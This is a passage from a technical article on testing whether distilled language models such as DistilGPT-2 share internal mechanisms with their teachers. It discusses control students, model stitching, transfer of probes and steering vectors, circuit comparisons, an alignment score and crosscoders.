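Distillation adds an estimated 0.04 to a student that already has the teacher's layers, but it may add more to a student without them. Suppose a fourth student, distilled from fresh weights, scored 0.84. Distillation would then have added 0.14, because this student had more room to improve. The fourth student is the relevant one for testing whether imitation alone can reproduce a teacher's internals, even if nobody would deploy it.

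Results also vary between random seeds, so each condition needs several runs, and the comparison should be between their distributions. If several runs of the same-start control ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, a single distilled student at 0.92 would be weak evidence that distillation had any effect.

The controls should also match the student in everything except the teacher's outputs, including details that seem unrelated to similarity. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Without regularization, none of the 48 pairs of independent runs at any finite sample size came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pairs agreed reliably once there was enough data. This is because a network can stretch its representation along some direction and undo the stretch in its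 final layer without changing its outputs, and weight decay removes most of this freedom. Their results with more realistic image networks were mixed, but a student trained with different weight decay from the distilled student would still be a poor control.

Width is another reason to keep the architecture fixed. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) cites earlier findings that networks differing only in their random starting weights are more similar the wider they are. Two wide teachers trained from different seeds would therefore be a misleading baseline for a narrow student.

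The paper measured CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then checked whether the pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The training objective had a large effect on this consistency, while architecture and model size did not seem to be major factors. Relative similarities between self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were more consistent across datasets than those between image classifiers or between models trained on images with text. The study measured the consistency of similarity rather than its level, so it doesn't show that models with the same objective are always more alike than models with the same architecture.

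Distillation changes the training objective, so a distilled student's advantage over its control may also vary between datasets. The invented gap of 0.04 might be 0.10 on news articles and zero on computer code. Researchers could check for this by computing all three scores on several kinds of text.

Another control is to train a second student on the outputs of a different teacher with similar ability, then compare both students with the first teacher. This tests whether the resemblance is specific to the teacher. If both students resemble the first teacher equally, distillation may have made its student more like capable models in general, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict. If the first teacher's student resembles it more, that student has probably acquired something particular to that teacher.

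### Which published studies have these controls?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka had no control student, so we can't divide up their DistilGPT-2 scores this way. The DistilBERT paper varied the starting weights but reported the effect on benchmark scores, not on internal similarity.

Fang and colleagues' scores from before distillation are a useful starting point, but they don't show how the student would have changed with the same amount of training and no teacher.

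The subliminal learning experiments used students of a neutral teacher as controls, which isolates the effect of the teacher's trait. But most of those experiments measured a change in behaviour. Using a similar design to measure internal similarity would also require comparing each student with both teachers.

Ojha and colleagues trained independent students for comparison throughout their work on image classifiers. In one experiment, they mapped the regions of an image that each network relied on to recognize an object. For each of 5,000 images, they recorded whether the distilled student's map or the independent student's map was closer to the teacher's. To check the baseline, they replaced the distilled student with a second independent one, and each student's map was closer about half the time. When the distilled student had learned from the teacher's probabilities, its map was closer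 significantly more often than that.

They also checked whether the distilled students were vulnerable only to images designed to fool their teacher. Images altered to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often, so distillation hadn't made students easier to fool in general.

Even agreement between a student's and teacher's outputs needs this kind of baseline. Ojha and colleagues cite earlier work in which distilled students did not necessarily agree with their teachers' predictions much more often than independently trained students did.

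## Testing whether a part of one model works in the other

With good controls, a similarity score can show that distillation made a student's activations more like its teacher's, but not that the teacher could use them. Researchers can test this by moving, for example, a block of layers, a linear probe or a steering vector from one model to the other and checking whether it still works.

### Model stitching

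Stitching joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. With DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, a researcher could do it as follows:

1. Run the student on a text and stop after its third layer, which is halfway through.
2. Multiply each token's vector by a 768 × 768 matrix and add a constant vector.
3. Feed the result into the teacher's seventh layer and run the teacher from there to the end.
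4. Train only the matrix and the constant vector, keeping both models' own weights fixed.
5. Measure the combined network's loss on new text.

The map has 590,592 parameters, less than 0.5% of GPT-2's. It can rotate, stretch and mix directions but can do little other computation. If we used a large nonlinear network instead, a low loss might only mean that the new network had learned the task.

If a linear map joins the student's first three layers to the teacher's last six and the combined network predicts text well, the student's layers have extracted the information the teacher's layers need, in a form that a linear map can convert. A high CKA score can't establish this, because the score barely changes when a student loses a low-variance direction that later layers may depend on. Good predictions are weaker evidence when the join is close to the output, because most of the computation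 is already done by that point. They also don't show that the student's own later layers use the information as the teacher's do.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together models of different sizes from the same family. They trained each map to reproduce the receiving model's activations, which is cheaper than training it on the final loss. The table gives the loss per token on OpenWebText:

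| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small's early layers, large's later layers | Large's early layers, small's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The early layers of GPT-2 small worked almost as well with GPT-2 medium's later layers as with their own. Every other combination was clearly worse than either model alone. Chen and colleagues take the results as support for a weak form of universality. The results also provide a rough baseline for distillation, because a student whose layers work no better than this with its teacher's may have gained nothing from imitating it.

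### Why a stitch can succeed for the wrong reason

The stop-sign models show how a trained map can hide a difference between student and teacher. The teacher's last step computes 10a + 10b − 15 from redness a and octagonal shape b, while the student represents only a. A map that copies a into both inputs makes the combined network compute 20a − 15. This network is correct on all the data, although the student has no information about shape.

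Smith and colleagues reported this problem in real image classifiers in 2025, when they successfully stitched together networks that relied on different cues. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. This network did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then joined its early layers to the later layers of a normal classifier, and the combined network still agreed closely with the normal classifier when the stitch was deep in the network. The map had converted information about the pixel into the kind of input the later layers normally received from a photograph.

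A map can even use a cue that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues took early layers from a network trained on ImageNet classes and later layers from a CIFAR-10 classifier, then trained a map between them on images with the coloured pixels. When they swapped the colours between classes, the combined network agreed less with the classifier, which shows that it was using the pixels. This happened whether they trained the map to match the correct labels, the classifier's outputs or its activations, so Chen and colleagues' choice of training objective doesn't rule out this problem.

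In their solution, invariance-aware stitching, they generate a counterpart to each training image by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the first network's activations at the stitch are nearly the same as for the real image. They then train the map on these generated images, with the second network's response to the same images as the target, and test it on real ones. The map should still work if the second network also responds similarly to each generated image and its original.

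In the stop-sign example, the student can't distinguish a stop sign from a red triangle, or a blue circle from a blue octagon. The teacher's logit is −5 for both the triangle and the blue octagon. A map trained on those two signs would make the combined network give −5 for everything, so it would no longer recognize a stop sign.

The method worked as intended on the network that relied on coloured pixels, whose agreement with the normal classifier fell quickly to chance at deeper stitches. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights lost much less agreement. The use of unfamiliar pixels also dropped sharply, often to nearly zero. Training the map on correct labels makes the method fail, because those labels don't depend on how the second network responds to the generated images.

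Athanasiadis and colleagues also computed CKA on the generated images. This revealed differences that ordinary CKA had missed, but the scores could still differ considerably from those of invariance-aware stitching. The stitching score is also easier to interpret, because it measures how closely the combined network reproduces another network's predictions.

These experiments covered only image classifiers, none of them a distilled student. In one large vision transformer, stitching trained on outputs failed even when both halves came from the same network, so it is useful to check first whether a model can be stitched into itself. The method would need to be adapted for language models, because a token can't be adjusted gradually like a pixel. Researchers might have to search for pairs of texts that the student represents almost identically.

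### Moving a probe or a steering vector

A cheaper test moves one direction at a time. Researchers run both models on the same ordinary texts, then use linear regression to predict each model's activations from the other's:

h_student ≈ M h_teacher + b

h_teacher ≈ N h_student + c

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that probes and steering vectors need different maps. Adding a steering vector v to the teacher's activations shifts the predicted student activations by Mv, because the constant b cancels. A teacher probe w needs the map N from student to teacher, and becomes Nᵀw by the same algebra as for models with identical outputs.

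Suppose the student's activations are the same as the teacher's except that the first dimension is ten times larger. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). These point in quite different directions, so a test that uses the wrong map could fail even though the models differ only in scale. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the map's constant term to the mapped steering vector, while Chen and colleagues leave it out.

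If a teacher's probe works on the student, the student represents the property along a corresponding direction. Successfully steering the student with a teacher's vector is evidence that the student's later layers also respond to that direction. Even within a single model, the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting truthful answers had only 21–64% of the steering effect of a simpler vector, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

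They then moved both kinds of direction, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment, between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Chen and colleagues moved probes between two Pythia models. They also took vectors meant to make a model answer in a particular language and moved them between two Gemma 2 models. The language figures below are averages over 20 languages.

| From → to | What moved | Result in the receiving model |
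|---|---|---|
| Any of Llama, Qwen and Gemma 3 → any other | Probes | 81–91% of its own probe's above-chance performance |
| Any of Llama, Qwen and Gemma 3 → any other | Steering vectors | 44–93% of its own vector's effect |
| Pythia-70M → 160M | Probes | Accuracy similar to its own probes |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | Language vectors | 29% of answers in the target language, against 54% with its own vectors |
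| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | Language vectors | 22% of answers in the target language, against 32% with its own vectors |

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and concept. Part of that gap comes from the scale, since the receiving models' own probes were close to perfect. On a scale that corrects for this, probes did better in 9 of the 12. The maps also fitted the text about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Probes and steering vectors both kept at least 80% of their performance in only two combinations, Llama to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen for sentiment.

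The Gemma 2 results varied widely between languages. The 9B model's German vector made the 2B model answer in German 79% of the time, compared with 81% for its own vector. For Hungarian, the figures were 6% and 72%. Transfer tended to work better for languages that are common in OpenWebText. The receiving model's own vector isn't always a good standard for comparison. The 9B model's own French vector made it answer in French only 9% of the time, while the 2B model's French vector did so 69% of the time.

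None of the pairs in the table is a student and its own teacher, but another experiment may have used such a pair. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors from 1B and 3B Llama 3 models had similar effects in the 8B model in most cases. Meta reportedly made those small models by pruning an 8B Llama and training them partly on the logits of larger Llama models. If so, however, the vectors were moved from student to teacher, and between models that shared starting weights.

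Probes can transfer between unrelated models with a loss of only 9–19%, so this test also needs a control student. Steering needs further controls, because a large enough push in any direction will change a model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compare vectors at strengths that cause the same KL divergence on neutral sentences. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares transferred vectors with random ones, and with vectors transferred by a map fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs.

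### Changing one factor of the input

Another approach looks only at how the two models' outputs respond to controlled changes in the input. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a paper from a 2023 workshop, treat each input as the product of underlying factors z, such as an object's shape and its background. A model f uses a set of factors I on an example if

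f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z for the factors in I

where g turns factors into an input. Any larger set also meets this condition, so the informative set is the smallest. Two models share a mechanism, in this sense, if changes to the same factors leave their outputs unchanged.

Turning a stop sign into a red triangle lowers the teacher's logit from 5 to −5 but leaves the student's at 5, so the two models don't share a mechanism. This definition doesn't require models to follow the same causal steps. A network that adds numbers with the clock algorithm and one that uses the pizza algorithm would count as sharing a mechanism if their answers change in the same way whenever either number changes.

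Wu and colleagues tested the idea on images with three possible cues to the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, an attached picture of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. They made seven datasets, each with a different combination of cues that predicted the class. They then used every combination of these datasets for training the teacher, distilling the student and testing it. All the teachers and students were ResNet-18 classifiers.

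They compared plain distillation with two alternatives. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for differences between the derivatives of the student's and teacher's outputs with respect to the input. This could detect the colour-only student even on an ordinary stop sign, where the teacher's logit has derivatives of 10 for colour and 10 for shape, and the student's has 20 and 0. Contrastive training rewards the student when its representation of an image can be matched with the teacher's representation of the same image rather than the teacher's representations of other images.

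Under plain distillation, students favoured the simplest cue. When the box predicted the class in both the teacher's and the student's data, students used it almost perfectly, at the expense of the photograph. Their teachers had the same bias, so the students were copying them fairly faithfully. But students could also learn to use the clothing when it predicted the class only in their own data, because the teacher used the box to label those images correctly and the clothing correlated with the labels.

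Jacobian matching made students slightly more likely to use the teacher's cues and slightly less likely to pick up new ones. Contrastive training brought students' outputs closest to their teachers' and reduced their reliance on the box, but it lowered accuracy by about 40%. When the cues in the teacher's data, the student's data and the test only partly overlapped, both methods transferred less than plain distillation. Wu and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of epochs, so some of these shortfalls might shrink with longer training.

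In a second experiment, on strings of bits, the teacher had learned a hard rule, and the distillation data also contained an easier rule that often gave the same answer. Students learned the hard rule unless the easy one worked on every distillation example. Jacobian matching helped them learn it faster when the two rules gave different answers on at least some examples.

These are early results on small artificial tasks, and Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. They are stronger evidence for a claim about distillation data than for either alternative method. Even if a teacher uses the right cue, its student may not if the data never separate that cue from an easier one. Ojha and colleagues' recolouring experiment applied a similar test to ordinary photographs, and the students acquired only part of their teacher's insensitivity to colour.

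### Which test to run

The choice of method depends mostly on access to the models. Klabunde and colleagues note that many output comparisons treat a model as a black box, while gradient-based ones need its internals. If only outputs are available, as with a model behind an API, researchers can change one factor of the input at a time and compare how the teacher, the student and a control student respond. Because researchers choose the factors, they may miss a cue they didn't think of.

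With only recorded activations from both models, researchers can fit a map between them and transfer a probe from one to the other, but they can't steer either model. If they also have the teacher's weights, they can map the student's activations into the teacher's later layers, so stitching in that direction doesn't require the student's weights.

With full weights for both models, it makes sense to transfer probes first, because they take little compute, and then steering vectors for any property whose probe works in the other model. Stitching the models together at several depths can then show where the teacher can no longer use the student's activations. If a stitched model performs well, it still needs to be tested on inputs where the likely cues point to different answers, because the map between the two models may rely on a shortcut.

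## Comparing circuits

Stitching and transferred vectors can show whether one model can use another's activations, but not which components produce the answer in either model. To find out, researchers trace the circuit for a task in both models and compare the two. Haskins and Adams have done this with GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, as have Faumi and Sumanathilaka.

### The procedure

1. Choose a task where each prompt has a correct next token and a tempting wrong one. A model's score is its logit difference, the correct token's logit minus the wrong token's. If the difference is x, the correct token is eˣ times as likely as the wrong one.
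2. Ablate heads and MLPs in each model. A component belongs to the circuit if removing it lowers the logit difference by more than a chosen threshold.
3. Find the connections by path patching, which changes a component's output for only one later component and so shows whether the task depends on the link between them.
4. Work out each component's role. The evidence includes which tokens a head attends to, what a linear probe can read from the residual stream after it, and how far patching in its original activation repairs the answer to a corrupted prompt.
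5. Match components that have the same role in both models, ablate each one, and compare the effects.

Haskins and Adams set the threshold at 20% of the original logit difference. They ablated a component by replacing its activation with its average over corrupted prompts, in which the task's numbers had been scrambled.

A circuit also has to account for the behaviour as a whole. With everything outside the circuit ablated, GPT-2 retained 81% of its logit difference on number sequences and DistilGPT-2 retained 80%. Ablating only the circuit reduced the logit difference from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT-2, so both models slightly favoured the wrong number. The circuits therefore include most of what each model uses for the task, although another search might have returned somewhat different ones.

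### Number sequences

The prompts in this task are strings of short phrases such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", and the model has to supply the next number. The wrong answer used for comparison is the last number in the prompt. GPT-2 assigns the correct number about 450 times the probability of the wrong one, and DistilGPT-2 assigns it about 43 times the probability.

Haskins and Adams found four important attention heads in the teacher and matched three of them to heads in the student. In the table, L4H1 means head 1 in layer 4, counting both from 0. The last two columns give the share of its logit difference that each model lost when they ablated the head.

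| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | L1H5 | none found | 27.8% | n/a |
| Detects the numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Moves the numbers to the last token | L7H11 | L3H11 | 41.6% | 72.8% |
| Produces the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | 34.9% | 77.6% |

Evidence beyond attention patterns also supports these roles. For example, a probe at the last token could identify the full sequence 41% of the time after the teacher's layer 6 and 70% after layer 7, where the mover head is. In the student, the probe's accuracy rose from 5% after layer 2 to 60% after layer 3. Earlier research had named the teacher's L1H5 for detecting similar items, but in further tests Haskins and Adams found that it mainly encodes the previous number.

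Even well-matched heads can differ in their output. The teacher's and student's successor heads, which produce the next number, both attend from the last token to the last number given. Haskins and Adams projected each head's output onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. The correct next number was among the top five tokens for 87% of prompts in the teacher and 97% in the student. But the last number given, which is the wrong answer, was also in the top five for 59% of prompts in the teacher and only 4% in the student. The student's head is more specialized, so other parts of the teacher may have to suppress the wrong answer.

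Haskins and Adams compared MLPs by averaging the cosine similarities between the three main directions along which each one's activations varied. The student's MLP 4 resembled both MLP 9 and MLP 10 in the teacher, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. All three are in layers where the correct number starts to appear under the logit lens. They conclude that the student merged the two teacher MLPs into one. The similarities alone can't establish this, because MLPs 9 and 10 might already have resembled each other. A better test would be to ablate both in the teacher and check whether the effect matches that of ablating MLP 4 in the student.

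They found no counterpart in the student for the teacher's MLP 8, which pushes the model towards repeating the last number. Ablating it raised the teacher's logit difference by 0.146. They suggest that distillation may filter out unhelpful behaviour like this.

### Many of the matches may be copies

In all three matched pairs, the student head has the same number within its layer as the teacher head (4, 11 and 1). With 12 heads per layer, this would happen by chance about once in 1,728 times.

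The student's starting weights probably explain the matching heads. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi et al., 2021) reports that DistilBERT started from layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 of BERT. DistilGPT-2 was trained with a similar procedure, which suggests that Hugging Face chose the same layers for it. If so, the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 started as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, and these are the layers that contain the matching heads.

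The missing components also fit this scheme, which leaves out the layers containing L1H5, MLP 8 and MLP 10. Distillation would then not have discarded L1H5 or filtered out MLP 8, because the student would never have had them. The student's MLP 4 would have started as a copy of the teacher's MLP 9, and only its resemblance to MLP 10 would need another explanation.

This is an inference from a related model and a few head numbers. Comparing the weights of each student layer with those of all 12 teacher layers would settle it. If the inference is correct, the number-sequence results are good evidence that copied heads can keep their roles through distillation, but they don't show that a student can acquire such heads by imitating outputs.

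### Greater reliance on fewer components

Ablating a matched head reduced the student's performance by a much larger fraction than the teacher's. Haskins and Adams attribute this to the student having fewer parameters and so less room for backups. The teacher seems to have at least one backup, L4H10, in the same layer as its number-detection head.

The percentages overstate the contrast because the student starts from a smaller logit difference. In logits, the three ablations reduce the teacher's logit difference by about 2.0, 2.5 and 2.1, and the student's by 3.3, 2.7 and 2.9. The drop is still larger in the student each time, but only by 0.2 for the mover heads.

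Haskins and Adams also ablated every head and MLP individually in three pairs of models. This table gives the average percentage drop in the logit difference on number sequences:

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student | Student ÷ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.6 |

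Every student here has half as many layers as its teacher, and therefore half as many components. If the ablation effects in student and teacher added up to the same total, the student's average effect per component would be twice the teacher's. The ratios are all above 2, so the difference in component count doesn't explain the whole gap, but it accounts for much of it in the BERT and Llama pairs.

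The BERT results are the hardest to interpret. Neither model is good at the task, and on the larger of two samples DistilBERT gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit, so its percentage changes are relative to a value near zero. Ablating the number-detection head reduced the logit difference by 7% in BERT and 100% in DistilBERT. Ablating the head that moves number information reduced it by 11% and 44%, respectively. As in the GPT-2 pair, the student seemed to have no counterpart to the teacher's similar-item head.

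By contrast, in one BERT result, the activations of the teacher's and student's last MLPs had a cosine similarity of 0.93, but ablating the MLP reduced the teacher's logit difference by 77% and the student's by only 5%. Judged by their activations alone, these MLPs would have seemed an excellent match, although only the teacher relied heavily on its MLP for this task.

The Llama pair gives better evidence of greater reliance because the student performed slightly better than its teacher, with a logit difference of 4.87 against 4.18. Haskins and Adams did not trace full circuits in models this large, but they did ablate individual components. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 were essential in both models. Ablating any other component lowered the teacher's performance by no more than 20%, but six others caused larger drops in the student. The pattern was similar on SimpleQA, a set of short factual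 questions, where 1.9% of the student's components and 0.7% of the teacher's each caused a drop of more than 10% when ablated.

It is unclear whether distillation or the smaller size makes students more reliant on single components. A six-layer model trained without a teacher might be just as fragile. A suitable control for the GPT-2 pair has existed since 2021, when Li and colleagues initialized a six-layer model from GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 and trained it on OpenWebText without using the teacher's outputs. Its zero-shot perplexity on WikiText-103 was 44.5, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT-2. Neither circuit study includes this model. If it had the same matched heads as DistilGPT-2 and lost as much performance when they were ablated, neither result could be attributed to distillation.

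### Greater-than comparisons

Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied two other tasks, with very different results. In one, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 43 is correct. They measured the total probability of the correct endings instead of a logit difference. It was 0.855 for GPT-2 and 0.750 for DistilGPT-2, so the student kept 87.7% of the teacher's performance.

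Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the final matrix to measure how much it adds to each token's logit. By this measure, the largest contributions came from around layer 9 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. The teacher's main comparison head is L9H1, and its best match in the student is L4H1. The average correlation between the two heads' attention weights was 0.945.

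The same two heads were the successor heads in the number-sequence study, so the match appears in two studies that used different tasks. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the result as the student actively remapping the teacher's mechanism into an earlier layer. But if DistilGPT-2's layer 4 was initialized as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, the head was there before training, and the result shows only that distillation preserved it.

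A high correlation between attention patterns also doesn't guarantee that two heads do the same job. On their other task, one student head had a correlation of 0.78 with a teacher head but didn't show the behaviour that makes the teacher's head useful. The correlation for L4H1 is higher, and the agreement with the number-sequence results strengthens the case that it does the same job as the matching teacher head. But they did not ablate L4H1 on the greater-than task or trace the paths into and out of it.

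Two early heads that encode the starting year, L0H1 and L1H5, were tested causally. On a corrupted prompt, patching in the original activation of L0H1 restored 61% of the lost probability in the teacher and 52% in the student. Patching in that of L1H5 restored 56% in the teacher and 47% in the student.

The L1H5 result is surprising because Haskins and Adams could not find a counterpart to this teacher head in the student. It also doesn't fully fit the proposal that the student's layer 1 was copied from the teacher's layer 2. The student's head may have learned the role during training, or the teacher's layer 2 may already have contained a head that could perform it. Either way, failing to find a counterpart on one task doesn't show that the student lacks one on other tasks.

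### Indirect object identification

Their other task was indirect object identification, the naming task with sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. GPT-2 was 94.8% accurate, with an average logit difference of 2.94, while DistilGPT-2 was 35.2% accurate, with an average logit difference of −0.47. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may simply favour names that appear more often, since the wrong name appears twice and the right one once, but they did not test this.

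In the teacher, name-mover heads carry out the last step of the circuit by attending to the correct name and copying it to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for counterparts among the 20 student components with the largest direct effects on the answer. Some had similar attention patterns, but none attended selectively to the correct name. The strongest layer in the teacher added 2.74 to the logit difference, while the strongest in the student added 0.017.

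Haskins and Adams also saw the student fail this task, but they found more of the circuit in the student. Its L2H11 attends to the previous token almost exactly as the teacher's L4H11 does. They also found a head that attends to earlier occurrences of a repeated name (an induction head) and a loose match for a name mover (L5H2). Both have much weaker attention than in the teacher. L5H2 was not among the best matches in the other study.

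Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the contrast between the two tasks to depth. In their view, a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's six layers, and the naming circuit has too many steps. They treat 19 of the naming circuit's 26 heads as absent from the student because those heads are in the teacher's layers 6 to 11. By the same reasoning, the comparison head in layer 9 would also be absent, but they found a close match for it in the student.

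Under the copying scheme, however, 15 of the 26 heads would have been in the student at the start, including three of the five name movers. One of these three, the teacher's L11H2, would have become the student's L5H2, the match that Haskins and Adams found. Their match for the induction head, L3H10, would have come from L7H10, also an induction head in the teacher's circuit.

However, the copied heads would not have formed a working circuit. In the teacher, induction heads detect that a name has been repeated, and S-inhibition heads then stop the name movers from attending to it. The copied heads of both types would all come from the teacher's layer 7 and end up in the student's layer 3. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't use each other's output. Training would therefore have had to rebuild the link between the two steps.

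This supports the view that depth matters, but it also suggests that whether a head survives depends on which layers the student started with. A student that started from layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would not have a copy of L9H1. If it still developed a similar comparison head, copying couldn't be the explanation. Li and colleagues trained a model like this on half of OpenWebText without a teacher, and its perplexity of 45.2 was close to DistilGPT-2's. Training a distilled version would be a useful way to test whether the head develops without being copied.

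### A single score for circuit similarity

Tracing circuits by hand takes a lot of work, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic alignment score. It is computed in three steps.

They start by ablating every component in each model and recording how far the logit difference falls. They then divide each drop by the largest one in that model to get the component's influence, I, which runs from 0 to 1. If an ablation improves performance, they set the influence to 0.

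Next, they match each teacher component c with the most similar student component of the same type, c′. Several teacher components can share a match. The similarity S(c, c′) is the cosine between average activations for heads, and between the main directions of variation for MLPs. The alignment score is then

A = average over c of S(c, c′) × (1 − |I_T(c) − I_S(c′)|)

where the subscripts T and S stand for the teacher and student. A pair adds close to 1 to the total if its components have similar activations and similar influence.

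They report these scores along with the average of the two models' logit differences and the gap between them, which determine each model's own logit difference:

| Models | Task | Alignment | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and Minitron | Factual questions | 0.981 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Llama 8B and Minitron | Number sequences | 0.978 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
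| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Number sequences | 0.945 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Sequences of number words | 0.940 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Naming task | 0.918 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Number sequences | 0.887 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Naming task | 0.880 | 3.15 | 1.35 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Sequences of number words | 0.841 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
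| GPT-2 and DistilBERT | Number sequences | 0.765 | 6.12 | −0.17 |

DistilGPT-2 scores 0.918 on the naming task even though it gives the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. With number words, it gives the wrong answer about five times the probability of the correct one, but its score of 0.940 is almost the same as its score with digits, which it usually gets right. DistilBERT scores lower than DistilGPT-2 on the naming task, even though, of the two, only DistilBERT can do it.

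Haskins and Adams see the weak link between scores and performance as evidence that the score measures internal computation, which can't always be inferred from outputs. That is possible in principle, since two models can share most of a mechanism and differ in one essential step. But the formula would also give high scores to students whose circuits are entirely different from their teachers'.

GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so the score averages over 156 pairs. Suppose 150 of these components have no influence on the task, and neither do their matches in the student. Suppose too that each of these pairs has a similarity of 0.95. Even if the remaining six pairs, which do all the work, add nothing, the score is

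A = (150 × 0.95 + 6 × 0)/156 = 0.91

If those six pairs matched as well as the others, the score would be 0.95. The scores of a completely different circuit and a very similar one would then differ by only 0.04.

Inactive components are likely to be highly similar in these pairs because all the students started with layers from their teachers. The matching step raises the similarity further by always choosing the most similar student component. For heads, averaging activations over prompts can also remove the information that matters. A name mover writes "Anna" for one prompt and "Tom" for another, and most of that difference disappears in the average.

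Scaling the influence values also hides failure. If the largest ablation effect is 2 logits in the teacher and 0.02 in the student, both components have an influence of 1. The score can therefore equate tiny fluctuations in a student that can't do the task with the teacher's most important steps. Because of the scaling, the score also wouldn't change if every ablation effect in the student doubled, so it is a poor measure of the greater reliance described above.

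Haskins and Adams tested the score by adding random noise to the student's activations, and the score fell until it levelled off near 0.2. This shows that the score responds to damaged activations, but a student with a different working circuit doesn't have damaged ones. Comparing GPT-2 with DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, gives a more realistic idea of a low score, and that score is still 0.765.

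The exact scores also depend on the method. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on number sequences, the main analysis gives a score of 0.945, with a 95% interval from 0.9445 to 0.9457. A separate analysis with 100 examples gives 0.865 for the standard version of the score. Versions that scale influence or match components differently give between 0.812 and 0.948. The three main pairs ranked in the same order in every version, with Llama first and BERT last, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

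Weighting each pair by the larger of its two influence values would remove the main problem. In the example with 156 components, the inactive pairs would then have no weight, and the score would be 0. Haskins and Adams suggest saving compute in large models by comparing only the most influential components, which would have some of the same benefit. They also recommend the score mainly for choosing between students that perform similarly on a task. This avoids comparing a working student with a failing one, but inactive components would still affect the score.

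### Lost mechanisms and lost abilities

A student can lose an ability without losing most of the mechanism behind it. DistilGPT-2 fails the naming task, but Haskins and Adams found that it has recognizable versions of several heads from the teacher's circuit. The student may fail because those heads are too weak, lack a connection, or are overwhelmed by a preference for repeated names.

The usual circuit methods can't easily distinguish these cases, because they measure how much each component contributes to a correct answer. If the student doesn't answer correctly, ablating or patching a component has little effect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found almost no effect when they patched the seven heads they considered available, but we would expect that result whether or not those heads still worked. They acknowledge that the student might have another way of doing part of the task.

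Other experiments could separate the possibilities. Researchers could test an induction head on random text that repeats itself, where it can succeed without any name movers. They could also map the teacher's activations into the student just before its copies of the name movers. If the student then gave the right name, that would show that its last step still works and the fault lies earlier. Finally, they could train the student briefly on the naming task and compare it with a control trained from fresh weights. A student that already has most of the parts should learn the task faster than the control.

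A student can also keep an ability without keeping the teacher's mechanism for it. From outputs alone, we couldn't rule out that the student scored 87.7% on the greater-than task by memorizing which years tend to follow which. The matched heads make that less likely, but a full comparison would have to trace the computation from the starting year to the answer in both models.

The evidence so far comes from a few short tasks, mostly in models with fewer than 130 million parameters. The Llama results extend the ablation findings to larger models, but not the circuit comparisons. No student in either study started from random weights. Without copied layers, there would be no reason to expect matching heads in the same numbered positions in student and teacher, and researchers would have to match every component by what it does.

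## Finding features gained or lost with crosscoders

Comparing circuits requires choosing a task in advance, so it can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to test. Comparing features over ordinary text covers more ground. A sparse autoencoder finds features in one model at a time, and the features found by separately trained autoencoders only partly overlap. A crosscoder avoids this mismatch by learning one list of features for several models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, partly for model diffing, the search for internal differences between models.

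### One code and two decoders

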